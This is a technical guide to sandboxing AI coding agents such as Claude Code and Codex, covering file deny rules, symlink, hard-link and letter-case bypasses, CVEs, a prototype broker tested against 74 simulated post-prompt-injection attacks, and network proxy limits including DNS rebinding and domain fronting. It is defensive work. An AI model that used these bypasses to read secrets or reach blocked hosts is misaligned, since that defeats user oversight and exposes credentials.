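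This condition makes it impossible to exclude one file from an allowed folder. Suppose Alice allows reading in `~/code/shop`. That rule covers `services/api/.env`, and adding a narrower rule with fewer rights changes nothing, because one permission in a layer is enough. She could add a second layer that allows everything in the project except `.env`, but that layer couldn't include a rule for `shop`, `services` or `api`, since all three contain the file. It would have to list everything else in those folders one by one, and any file created later in `services/api` would be unreadable.

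A Landlock rule can't contain a pattern, because the program identifies a folder by opening it and passing the open folder to the kernel, not by giving a name to match. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* states the general principle that rules should control access to kernel objects rather than filter system call arguments. A policy that contains `**/*.env` therefore needs another mechanism on Linux, such as bubblewrap's mounts.

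Landlock provides useful guarantees for whole folders. A process can add restrictions to itself but can never remove them. It also can't gain access to a file by moving it to a folder with wider permissions, because the kernel refuses the move. But the restrictions don't cover files the process opened before they took effect, so a harness has to close any sensitive files before it runs a command. Landlock also can't yet restrict some operations, including looking up a file's size and dates.

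### How Codex turns a pattern into a list of files

Codex finds the files that match a deny pattern on Linux before it starts the sandbox. *linux sandbox*, a set of notes from Codex's source repository, describes the process:

1. Codex searches for matching files, normally with a program called ripgrep. The search includes hidden files and files that Git ignores, which is important because `.env` is usually both.
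2. If ripgrep isn't installed, Codex uses its own search. If ripgrep fails for any other reason, Codex doesn't build the sandbox.
3. Codex uses bubblewrap to mask every file it found, including files that matching symlinks lead to.
4. The command starts.

Searching a large project takes time, so Alice's profile limits the depth with `glob_scan_max_depth = 3`. The patterns that OpenAI offers as an alternative stop at `*/*/*.env`, which suggests that a limit of 3 covers the top folder and two levels below it. Applied to `**/*.env` in Alice's project, with a few files added, the limit works like this:

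| File in `shop` | Level | With a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `prod.env` | 1 | Hidden |
| `services/test.env` | 2 | Hidden |
| `services/api/.env` | 3 | Hidden |
| `services/api/config/prod.env` | 4 | Readable |

The last file matches `**/*.env`, so someone reading the profile would expect Codex to hide it. Codex would do so on a Mac, because the depth limit applies only to Linux and Windows. If a team shares one profile, a secret could therefore be readable on some members' computers but not on others. The sample profile in *linux sandbox* sets the limit to 2, which would expose `services/api/.env` as well.

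Alice can list her environment files with `find . -name '*.env'`, count the levels in the deepest path, and set the depth limit at least that high. She can also add an entry for a deeply nested file by its exact path, which needs no search.

A list made in advance also misses files that appear while the command is running. According to its documentation, *ai-jail 1.14.0*, another sandbox for agents, matches patterns only against existing files, and it gives a warning and skips any pattern with no matches. This gap is usually small for secrets, because a command that creates a `.env` file already has the contents. The risk comes mainly from other programs that write one while the command runs.

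On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a Git repository that the agent later creates or downloads inside the project. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it protects hooks in new repositories too. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything that an unattended session created.

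*linux sandbox* describes a change to Codex that deals with one case of this kind by stopping commands from creating a missing `.codex` folder on macOS and Linux. The change doesn't cover `.agents`, so users should still create that folder in advance.

### What runs outside the shell sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't restrict everything Claude reads, and the University of Vermont calls assuming that it does the most common mistake. The Read tool runs inside the harness, which is outside the sandbox, so Alice's `denyRead` entry has no effect on it. Her settings therefore also include `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`.

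Anthropic's current documentation says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in 2025, its article *Beyond permission prompts* overstated what a sandbox around shell commands can do by saying that it kept even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated".

According to Anthropic, Claude Code also starts other processes with the user's full access, including hooks, local MCP servers, language servers (which analyse source code), and the command that fills the status line. Suppose Alice installs an MCP server that searches documents anywhere in her home folder. Her Read rules apply only to Claude Code's built-in tools and her sandbox only to shell commands, so neither stops the server from returning the contents of `services/api/.env`. She can deny the server's search tool by name, but a rule in her settings file can't limit it to certain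 folders, because Claude Code skips any MCP rule there that has parentheses.

Users can also take commands out of the sandbox with the `excludedCommands` setting, which is for commands that don't work inside it, such as `docker compose *`. Claude Code matches these entries against the command text, but here a failed match is safe because the command stays in the sandbox. A matching command is risky when Claude can edit the files it reads. Docker Compose follows instructions in a file that is usually part of the project, so Claude could change that file and then run the new instructions outside the sandbox. The same applies to any excluded script that Claude can edit. Anthropic recommends giving a command access to one more folder or host, where that is enough, instead of excluding it.

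According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox applies to its built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts. MCP servers, app connectors and tools that control the browser or the computer have separate controls, so a `deny` entry in a Codex profile doesn't apply to them.

### Putting the whole agent inside one boundary

To cover these tools too, a developer can run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The same limits then apply to the harness, its commands, and the hooks and local MCP servers it starts. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

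If Alice used a container, she would mount only `~/code/shop` from her home folder, so processes in the container could not see her SSH and AWS keys. They could still see `services/api/.env`, which is part of the project, unless she covered it with an empty file or moved it elsewhere. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own kernel, while a container shares the host's.

The sandbox runtime puts the whole Claude Code process under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits as the shell sandbox, with no container to set up. Anthropic still describes it as a beta research preview. Claude Code needs write access to its own folder, `~/.claude`, which also holds settings that the agent shouldn't change. The runtime protects some configuration files itself, and Anthropic tells users to add the others to `denyWrite`.

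A boundary around everything must also let the harness use its own login and connect to the model's provider. Without further limits, every test and install script inside the boundary can do the same. Anthropic therefore suggests running the shell sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so that commands have tighter limits than the harness.

### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox can fail to start for ordinary reasons. On Linux, bubblewrap may be missing, or the system may block it from creating the separate view it needs, as Ubuntu 24.04 and later do by default. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. When a sandbox can't start, the program may carry on without the protection (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

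If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs shell commands without one unless the policy sets `failIfUnavailable`, as Alice's does. If a colleague copies her policy without that setting to a new Linux laptop that lacks bubblewrap, which the sandbox needs, Claude Code still starts and the Read rules still apply to the file tools, but a test program can open `.env`.

Some protection remains because Claude Code's automatic approval of sandboxed commands no longer applies. Commands go through the normal permission rules instead, so in Manual mode the colleague sees more prompts than usual. But a command with its own allow rule, such as `npm test`, runs without a prompt or a sandbox.

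If `failIfUnavailable` is on, Claude Code will not start on Windows machines without WSL2, so an organisation with such machines needs a separate arrangement for their users.

Codex fails closed in more cases, since it refuses policies that it can't enforce. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex shows a warning and uses a bundled copy, according to *linux sandbox*. On WSL1, an older version of Windows Subsystem for Linux that can't support bubblewrap, it rejects the commands. Its fallback methods can't enforce some policies that deny part of a folder and allow the rest. Landlock can't express such a policy, so running the command anyway would mean ignoring the denial.

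A coding agent should stop if its sandbox is missing, because the sandbox is often the reason the user stopped approving each command. Failing open can make sense for ordinary software, such as a document viewer that restricts itself as an extra precaution. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock features the kernel supports and drop the others, because developers don't know which kernel their users have, and partial protection is better than none.

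A missing or empty configuration can give an agent more or less access than intended. If the sandbox runtime finds no settings file at its usual location, it starts with defaults that block the network and most writes. These defaults restrict writes safely but omit the user's `denyRead` entries, so Anthropic warns that a clean start doesn't prove the settings loaded. If the file exists but is empty or invalid, the runtime refuses to start. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records an early bug in which a policy with no allowed domains left the network open. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16.

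Alice can check Claude Code's shell sandbox by asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create a file outside the project. If the file appears and she hasn't made her home folder writable, the sandbox is not working.

### Which check covers which tool

The table covers Claude Code. "Yes" means the check applies to the tool if the policy contains a suitable rule. The last column applies when Alice starts Claude Code inside the container, virtual machine or sandbox runtime.

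| Tool or process | Read and Edit rules | Bash rules | Shell sandbox | Boundary around all of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, Edit and Write | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Grep and Glob | Best effort | No | No | Yes |
| Recognised file commands, such as `cat` | For files named in the command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests, scripts and package installs | No | Only the command that starts them | Yes | Yes |
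| Excluded commands and approved retries outside the sandbox | For files named in recognised commands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local MCP servers | No, but a rule can deny a tool by name | No | No | Yes |
| Hooks and language servers | No | No | No | Yes |

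## When a path name and the file it opens differ

Alice's deny rule `Read(.env*)` matches names, but the kernel opens files. A file can have several names, and one name can lead to different files at different times. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published exploits against coding agents to this gap between names and files. In each case, a check approved a name, and a later step resolved it to a different file or action.

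Harnesses can prevent some mismatches between a path name and the file it opens by working out the file's canonical path before they apply a rule. To do this, a program follows every symlink, resolves the relative parts and settles on one spelling, which removes some differences in letter case. The other causes in the table below need other fixes.

| Cause | Illustration | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Relative parts | `docs/../secrets/db.txt` begins with `docs` but leads to `secrets` | Resolve the path before comparing it |
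| Prefix comparison | `/home/alice/code/shop-old` begins with `/home/alice/code/shop` | Resolve the path, then compare whole folder names |
| Symlink | `notes.txt` points to `.env` | Check the file that the link leads to |
| Hard link | `CHANGELOG.txt` is a second name for `.env` | Refuse or ask when a file has more than one name |
| Letter case | `.ENV` opens `.env` on most Macs | Ignore case where the file system does |
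| Renamed folder | A folder called `ci` becomes `.github` after a program writes a workflow in it | Protect the folder's name as well as its contents |
| Change between check and use | A folder turns into a symlink after the check | Open without following links, then confirm that the file is the one checked |

### Relative parts and shared prefixes

In a path, `..` means the parent folder. Some programs delete each `..` from the text, along with the folder name before it. That gives the wrong answer if the folder is a symlink. If `docs` links to a folder elsewhere on the disk, the kernel follows the link first, so `docs/..` means the parent of that other folder. A program has to resolve links and relative parts such as `..` in the order they occur.

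Even with the right path, a program can compare it badly. This Python example tests whether a file is inside Alice's project in two ways:

```python
from pathlib import Path

project = Path("/home/alice/code/shop")
wanted = Path("/home/alice/code/shop-old/.env")

str(wanted).startswith(str(project))   # True, which is wrong
wanted.is_relative_to(project)         # False, which is right
```

The first test compares characters, and the second compares whole folder names. Neither follows links or resolves `..`, so the program must do both beforehand.

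Anthropic's Filesystem server, a reference MCP server that gives agents access to chosen folders, once had a flaw of this kind, listed as CVE-2025-53110 in a public catalogue of security flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.3 instead of 0.6.4, but both recommend 2025.7.1. GitLab credits Elad Beber of Cymulate with reporting the flaw.

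The same comparison still appears in new designs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) gives pseudocode for limiting where an agent, such as a documentation writer, can save files. It resolves relative parts, rejects any `..` that remains, and tests whether the path starts with an allowed one. If the allowed entry were `docs` without a final slash, the test would also accept `docs-private`. The pseudocode also doesn't resolve links, though a finished program might handle both cases.

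### Symlinks and hard links

A symlink is a file that contains another path. When a program opens the link, the kernel normally opens the file at that path instead. Git can store symlinks, so a downloaded repository may contain one that points outside the project.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail*, symlinks inside the Filesystem server's allowed folders could also give access to files the user hadn't meant to share. The same versions fixed this flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* attributes the flaw to the server's error handling. The server tried to resolve links, but if that failed, it could let the request through. A check should refuse any path it can't resolve.

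Claude Code's handling of symlinks has needed two fixes. Versions before 1.0.120 ignored symlinks when checking deny rules, so Claude could read a denied file through a symlink to it (CVE-2025-59829; OSV, 2025). Versions before 2.1.7 allowed the same thing (CVE-2026-25724; MITRE, 2026), so the first fix had either missed a case or stopped working in a later version.

A hard link is harder to detect than a symbolic link because it doesn't point to another path. If `.env` and `CHANGELOG.txt` are hard links to the same file, resolving `CHANGELOG.txt` just gives `CHANGELOG.txt`. A rule about `.env` won't match when the agent opens `CHANGELOG.txt`, whether the harness or a path-based sandbox applies the rule. The file system records how many names a file has, so a check can flag any file with more than one.

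Git doesn't store hard links, but unpacking an archive or running a command can create them. Alice can run `find . -type l` to list the symlinks in her project and `find . -type f -links +1` to list files with more than one name. Many of the hard links may be harmless, such as those Git can create among its own files when it clones a repository from another folder on the same disk.

### Why Claude Code treats allow and deny rules differently

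When Claude asks for a path that goes through a symlink, Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the path it resolves to. Anthropic says an allow rule applies only if both paths match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

Suppose Alice has the allow rule `Edit(services/**)` and the deny rule `Read(.env*)`, and her project contains a few links:

| Path Claude requests | File it leads to | Allow rule | Deny rule |
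|---|---|---|---|
| `services/api/orders.js` | The same file | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| `services/common/log.js` | `~/code/common/log.js` | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| `notes.txt` | `services/api/.env` | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| `.env.help` | `docs/settings.txt` | Doesn't apply | Applies |

In the second row, `services/common` is a link to a folder outside the project. The requested path matches the allow rule but the real path doesn't, so Claude Code falls back on the permission mode. In Alice's `dontAsk` mode, it refuses the edit. The last row shows a drawback of the method. Claude can't read a harmless help file through a link whose name begins with `.env`, but Alice will notice the refusal and can rename the link. If Claude Code required both paths to match a deny rule, `notes.txt` would have exposed the password without any error.

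A link can also give a folder two paths. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. A deny rule for `Read(//etc/**)` now covers files under both paths, but before version 2.1.268 it didn't cover files requested through `/private/etc`.

A link can hide which file is being written from the user as well as from the harness. Commey cites research by Wiz in which six coding assistants followed a link in the project and wrote to a file in the user's home folder. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so a user could approve the change without knowing which file it affected.

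Claude Code's Edit and Write tools won't write to a path that is itself a symlink and direct Claude to the target instead. A write can still reach a file through a symlinked folder. If the file's real location is outside the working directories, Claude Code doesn't approve the write automatically in `acceptEdits` mode. In auto mode, it asks the user unless an allow rule covers the write, and the prompt shows the real location.

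### Letter case, renamed folders and late changes

Windows and macOS normally treat `.env` and `.ENV` as the same name, while Linux normally treats them as different files. The code editor Cursor used case-sensitive comparisons to protect files such as `.cursor/mcp.json`. On a file system that ignores case, a prompt injection could therefore lead the agent to change a protected file and run an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025) lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected and 1.7 as fixed. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that Cursor now normalizes paths and ignores case when comparing them.

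Fixing the check in Cursor's editor did not fix a similar flaw in how its command-line agent protected `.cursor/cli.json`. MITRE (2025) lists version 1.7 and earlier as affected, and says that as of 3 October 2025 the developers had written a fix but not released it (CVE-2025-61593).

Resolving a path usually gives an existing file's actual capitalization, because the file system returns the spelling it has stored. A new file has no stored spelling yet. If an agent creates a folder called `.VSCODE` on a Mac, the editor will find it when it looks for `.vscode`, so the rule has to ignore case when the folder is created. On Linux, ignoring case would make an allow rule for `docs` also cover a separate folder called `Docs`. The check should therefore treat case the way the project's file system does. Alice can add two requests to her dummy-file test, one for `.ENV` and one through a symlink.

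Renaming a folder changes the path of everything inside it. If a rule protects only the contents of `.github`, a program can write the files in another folder and then rename that folder to `.github`. A program can also rename `secrets` to `old`, so that a rule for `secrets/**` no longer matches the files inside. A sandbox can prevent both by blocking programs from creating, renaming or removing any folder that a rule names. It should also block writes to files it blocks programs from reading, because macOS treats renaming or hard-linking a file as a write to it.

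The last cause is a race: after a harness checks a path but before it opens the file, another process can replace a folder in the path with a link. An agent doesn't have to make this swap itself if it can start a command that leaves a process running in the background. Checking the path twice shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

### A sound check in seven steps

Commey's system reads files with a check that deals with most of these causes together:

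1. Start from the workspace and resolve the requested path as the kernel would, following links and `..` in order. For a new file, resolve the folders that exist and add the remaining names as written, refusing any `..` among them. If the path can't be resolved, refuse the request.
2. Confirm that the result is inside the workspace, and compare it with the rules one whole name at a time.
3. Ignore letter case in this comparison if the file system does.
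4. If the file has more than one hard link, refuse the request or ask the user.
5. Record the file's device and inode numbers. Together they identify the file on that machine, whatever its name.
6. Open the workspace folder, then each folder on the resolved path, then the file, refusing to follow a link at any point.
7. Compare the opened file's numbers with the recorded ones, and read the file only if they match.

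Suppose Claude asks for `docs/../notes.txt`, and `notes.txt` is a symlink to `services/api/.env`. The first step resolves the request to the full path of the `.env` file, and the second finds the rule that denies access to that file.

Suppose `notes.txt` is an ordinary file during the check, and a background process then replaces it with that symlink. Step 6 stops the read because the resolved path contained no links, so any link the harness finds there must be new. If the process puts a hard link to `.env` there instead, the file opens normally, but the harness finds the wrong inode number in step 7.

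To finish a write, Commey's program creates a temporary file in the folder it has reached and then renames that file over the target path. If that path is a symlink, the rename replaces the link and leaves the file it points to unchanged.

The sandbox still has to apply the same rules to test programs and other processes that open files themselves.

### Commey's broker and its 26 path rules

Commey built the check into a macOS prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). The agent runs in a cell, a sandboxed process that can't read the project, use the network or start another program. It can only send signed requests to a broker, a separate program that the user trusts. The broker identifies the sender, resolves the request to a particular file, program or network address, and applies the policy. It then consults a reviewer if necessary, carries out the request and records the result.

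The default policy has 26 path rules, written as globs relative to the workspace. The first matching rule applies, and a path that matches no rule is open. Commey sorts the rules into three groups:

- Reading or writing likely credentials, such as `**/.env`, `**/*.pem` and `**/.netrc`, needs approval.
- Writing files that other tools will later run or obey, such as CI workflows and editor settings, needs approval.
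- Nothing may write to `.git`, in any letter case, except Git itself.

Some rules in the second group match a file that gives a folder its function. For example, an editor recognises a Python virtual environment by its contents, so the policy protects `**/pyvenv.cfg` instead of a folder called `.venv`, and the rule still applies if the folder is renamed.

The broker also turns the path rules into a Seatbelt sandbox for each program it starts. Seatbelt applies the last rule that matches, so the broker writes the rules in reverse order. The sandbox refuses anything the broker would hold for a reviewer, because a running program has no way to request approval. Commey tested 52 combinations of path and access, and the broker and sandbox gave the expected result each time, including in three cases where they are meant to differ.

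Approval requests also show the file that a path opens. If the agent requests `config.txt` and that is a link to `.env`, the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. The approval allows one read of `.env` and expires after ten minutes.

### The results of 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks, assuming that a prompt injection has already succeeded and the attacker controls everything in the cell. In some, the attacker has also planted files in the project. A separate test checks whether each attack reached its goal, for instance by looking for a dummy secret in a server's log. With no defences, all 74 succeeded.

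Commey then compared ZTAC with two simpler systems. The first is a tool allowlist, which accepts certain Git commands, listed hosts and relative paths without `..`. The second adds a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. Commands in the sandbox can read the whole disk but can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they have no network access.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
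|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent process bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

Seven attacks on files succeeded even with the command sandbox. Three used symlinks that led outside the workspace, and three reached `.env` through a symlink, a hard link or a file name written with capital letters. The seventh read `.env` directly, which worked because neither comparison system had a rule against it.

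The total of 56 therefore makes current products look weaker than they can be. Alice's policy for Claude Code would block the plain request for `.env`, and her sandbox would stop a Python script from reading it. Another 11 attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the comparison systems had no defence against either. The sandboxed system still failed to stop 45 of the other 63 attacks, so the gap remains large.

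Commey also removed ZTAC's defences to see what each contributes. Five more attacks succeeded without the step that resolves names to files, and seven more without the path rules in the program sandbox. Commey ran the race ten times in each configuration. It succeeded every time when ZTAC both followed links and let programs leave processes running, and never when ZTAC blocked either.

Ten of the attacks copy the mechanisms of incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none of them, and the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

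The two attacks that ZTAC failed to stop sent a secret to a permitted address, one in encoded form and the other in two halves. The broker searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, and it found none in either attack. Whether the 14 held attacks would succeed depends on the reviewer. Commey counted an attack as held if the reviewer did nothing, and didn't study how often a person would approve one by mistake.

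### What ZTAC couldn't run

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, and 4 of 7 longer workflows. Both comparison systems completed everything. The three failed operations were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment, and reading environment settings through Python. The three failed workflows involved a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and `git commit -a`, which includes changes that nobody has staged for review.

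The ban on starting processes helps to prevent races, but it is a serious restriction. Alice's `npm test` starts a test program, so the prototype couldn't run it. Commey calls the ban blunt and suggests that a system could lift it by guaranteeing that every process ends with the request. The extra time matters less. A request that does no work takes a median of 4 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds longer.

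### Flaws in Commey's own matcher

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven were gaps between a name and what it stood for:

- An approval covered the path in the request, so the agent could redirect a link after the reviewer had agreed. The approval now covers the resolved file.
- An approved commit could include changes that the agent staged later. The approval now covers the staged content.
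- The broker refused links only in the last part of a path, so a folder could turn into a link after the check. It now opens each folder in turn.
- A program could write files in an ordinary folder and then give the folder a protected name. The sandbox now guards those names.
- A new file in `.VSCODE` matched no rule, because the broker compared case. It now ignores case.
- The broker copied file names into the sandbox's rules without escaping special characters, so a name could change the rules. It now escapes them.
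- A program could read `.env` through an existing hard link, although the broker would have held the same read for review. The broker now refuses to start any program while the workspace contains a file with several names.

The eighth was an ordinary bug that broke `git diff`. The fix for hard links is crude because one harmless link in the project stops every program from starting.

Commey knew this type of error well and designed the system to prevent it, but still made it seven times, so other harnesses probably have similar flaws. The result of 2 successful attacks in 74 is for ZTAC after these repairs, and the 74 attacks include tests for them. Someone else's attacks might succeed more often, and Commey reports that extending the set kept revealing new aliases.

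The evidence has other limits. One person designed the system, the attacks and the comparison, with help from AI tools, and tested them on one small Python project. No model generated the attacks, and Commey didn't connect an existing coding agent to the broker or run the commercial products that the command sandbox imitates. The prototype runs only on macOS. Its protection against races assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the project during a request, which may not hold if Alice has the same folder open in her editor.

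## Network destinations and credentials

A secret on Alice's machine does harm mainly when a program sends it elsewhere or logs in with it. File rules reduce the number of secrets an agent can read, but they miss some, such as those in the backup file `prod.env.bak`, and they can't withhold a token that the task needs. A policy therefore also has to limit where commands can connect and how they can use a credential.

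File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without a network limit, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without a file limit, it could alter system files to gain network access, so an exception to one limit can undo the other. A command that Alice lists in `excludedCommands` runs outside both limits.

### From a command to a server

Suppose Claude runs `npm install` in the sandbox to add a package. npm needs to reach `registry.npmjs.org`, which Alice has listed under `sandbox.network.allowedDomains`. The connection goes through these steps:

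1. The command starts without a direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace, a private view of the network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic.
2. npm reads the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and asks the proxy to connect it to `registry.npmjs.org`.
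3. The proxy compares that name with the denied and allowed domains. A denied entry takes precedence.
4. The proxy looks up the name's IP address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses.
5. The proxy connects to the registry and relays data in both directions.

The environment variables only give npm the proxy's address. The missing direct route enforces the limit, so programs that ignore the variables, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host. A 403 reply from the proxy means that it refused the host. On Linux, "Network is unreachable" suggests that the tool tried to connect without the proxy, which adding a domain to the allowlist won't fix.

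Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, and the permission mode determines whether a command can connect to an unlisted host. In Manual mode, the user is prompted. In `dontAsk` mode, which Alice uses, the connection is blocked. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it is allowed unless a stricter setting, such as `strictAllowlist`, is on. If the user approves a host in Manual mode, every command can connect to it for the rest of the session. In auto mode, Claude lists the extra hosts each command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. Access to those hosts ends when the command finishes, so a malicious test can't use access that Claude requested for an earlier download.

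The sandbox's list of allowed domains applies only to sandboxed commands. WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for reading web pages, follows permission rules instead. But an allow rule such as `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` also adds `example.com` to the sandbox's list, so a developer who lets Claude read a documentation site without prompts also lets every sandboxed test script connect to it.

Codex keeps the network off by default, but switching it on can open more than the user expects. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the older setting `network_access = true` gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the `network_proxy` feature. In a permission profile, `enabled = true` doesn't start the proxy by itself either, and OpenAI says most profiles should define domain rules as well. Alice adds these lines to her Codex profile:

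```toml
[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
"api.github.com" = "allow"
```

Docker's sandboxes send all outbound TCP traffic, including SSH, through a proxy on the host. Docker's *Local policy* offers a Balanced preset that allows a built-in list of AI providers, package managers, code hosts and cloud services, and holds other requests for approval. This list is convenient but much wider than Alice's two hosts. The Locked Down preset starts without one.

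### How host patterns differ

In a name such as `api.example.com`, each part between dots is a label. The name `example.com` is the apex of the domain, and names that add labels in front of it are subdomains. Codex and Claude Code both accept wildcards, with different meanings:

| Entry | Codex | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | `example.com` only | `example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` | `api.example.com`; the documentation doesn't mention the apex |
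| `**.example.com` | Both | Not a documented form |
| `example.com:443` | The same as `example.com`, because Codex drops the port | `example.com` on port 443 only |
| `*` | Any public host, in allow rules only | Any host, when written as `WebFetch(domain:*)` |

For Claude Code, listing both `example.com` and `*.example.com` covers the apex domain whether or not the wildcard matches it. In Docker's rules, `*` matches only one label, so `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `v2.api.example.com`, which needs `**.example.com`.

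In Codex, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not the apex domain, `example.com`. If Alice allows `*.example.com` and a command needs `example.com`, the command fails and she notices. If she allows `*` and denies `*.example.com`, commands can still reach `example.com` without an error. A Codex rule meant to block the whole domain should use `**.example.com`.

A wildcard in a WebFetch rule can also have no effect on the sandbox. `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` matches page fetches, but the sandbox accepts wildcards only as a leading `*.` or a bare `*`. This is harmless in an allow rule, but if a deny rule has that form, shell commands can still connect to any matching host that another rule allows.

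### Why an allowed name can lead to a local address

Whoever controls a domain's DNS records chooses the address its name translates to. An attacker who controls a subdomain under an allowed wildcard could point it at Alice's machine. Many local services require no password because their developers expect only the user's programs to connect.

On a machine rented from a cloud provider, a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 gives programs information about the machine, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. Alice's laptop has no such service, but she would need to take particular care with this address if she moved her agent to a cloud server.

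Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to this address, the machine's own addresses or loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1, through which a machine connects to itself. The exception is `localhost`. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

The address check applies only to hostnames. If a command gives the proxy a numeric address, the domain lists and permission mode determine whether the request is allowed, so `bypassPermissions` mode could let a command reach the metadata service. Adding `169.254.169.254` to `deniedDomains` prevents this, because Claude Code enforces denied entries in every mode. Claude Code also skips the address check when it forwards traffic through a corporate proxy, because that proxy looks up the name, so the corporate proxy needs its own rule.

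Claude Code lets an allowed domain name resolve to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, which organisations use for internal servers. Codex blocks private addresses even for allowed names, unless the user sets `allow_local_binding` to true. A wildcard for a company's domain may therefore let Claude Code reach internal servers that Codex would block by default.

Codex refuses a hostname if its DNS lookup fails or times out, but OpenAI describes the address check as best-effort. An attacker's DNS server can give a public address during the check and a local one moments later, when the connection starts. This attack, called DNS rebinding, exploits the same kind of gap as replacing a file after it is checked but before it is opened. OpenAI says that full prevention would require connecting to the exact address that passed the check, and advises users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a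 lower layer, such as a firewall.

### Localhost services and Unix sockets

Alice's tests need a database, which she runs at `localhost`. On Linux, Claude Code gives each sandboxed command a private `localhost`, so the tests can't reach a database that she started in another terminal. They can reach one that the test command starts itself, which is safer because it needs no exception.

On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` lets commands connect to local servers, but it opens every port on `localhost`. One of those ports might belong to a debugger that runs outside the sandbox and accepts commands from any program that connects. For a web server with a development name such as `myapp.test`, Alice can allow both the name and `127.0.0.1:8080`, which opens one port to tools that use the proxy.

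A Unix socket connects programs on the same machine through a file path, so domain rules don't apply to it. The Docker service and ssh-agent both accept connections this way. Claude Code blocks Unix sockets by default on macOS and lets the user list exceptions by path in `allowUnixSockets`. On Linux, its filter can't distinguish sockets by path, so the user can only block all of them or allow all of them.

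The Linux filter is also an optional package. Without it, the sandbox still starts but doesn't block Unix sockets, even if `failIfUnavailable` is on. Alice can check for it in the Dependencies tab in `/sandbox` before relying on this protection. On WSL2, allowing all sockets also lets a sandboxed command start Windows programs outside the sandbox. Codex accepts `allow` and `deny` entries for individual socket paths, and OpenAI recommends using them sparingly.

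### What the proxy can't see

Most connections use TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. Once Claude Code's proxy has connected npm to the registry, it relays encrypted data. It has access to the host name, the port and the amount of data, but not the page, the account or the contents. An entry for `api.github.com` therefore can't allow a command to read an issue but block it from deleting a repository. It also can't stop a command from sending a secret to an allowed host.

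Limits on request type have the same gap. docs.rs' *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3* describes a mode that accepts only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the HTTP methods that normally read data without changing it. The limit doesn't apply to HTTPS connections, because the proxy passes them through without reading the requests inside.

The proxy relies on the program to supply the host name. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines and may choose the site by a name inside the encrypted request. A program can give the proxy an allowed name and then ask the server for a different site, a technique known as domain fronting. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use it to reach hosts outside the allowlist. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes for agents, checks the name sent unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection on port 443, but the program supplies that name too.

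A proxy has to terminate TLS to read encrypted requests. It presents its own certificate to the command, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. The proxy can then apply finer rules. Docker's policies, for example, can match the method, path and query of HTTP traffic to allow only part of an API. The proxy can also read everything the command sends through it, including passwords.

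Claude Code's experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting terminates TLS to insert credentials, but doesn't filter content. An organisation that wants filtering can supply its own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address checks don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so the proxy has to perform those checks itself.

### Remove, deny or mask

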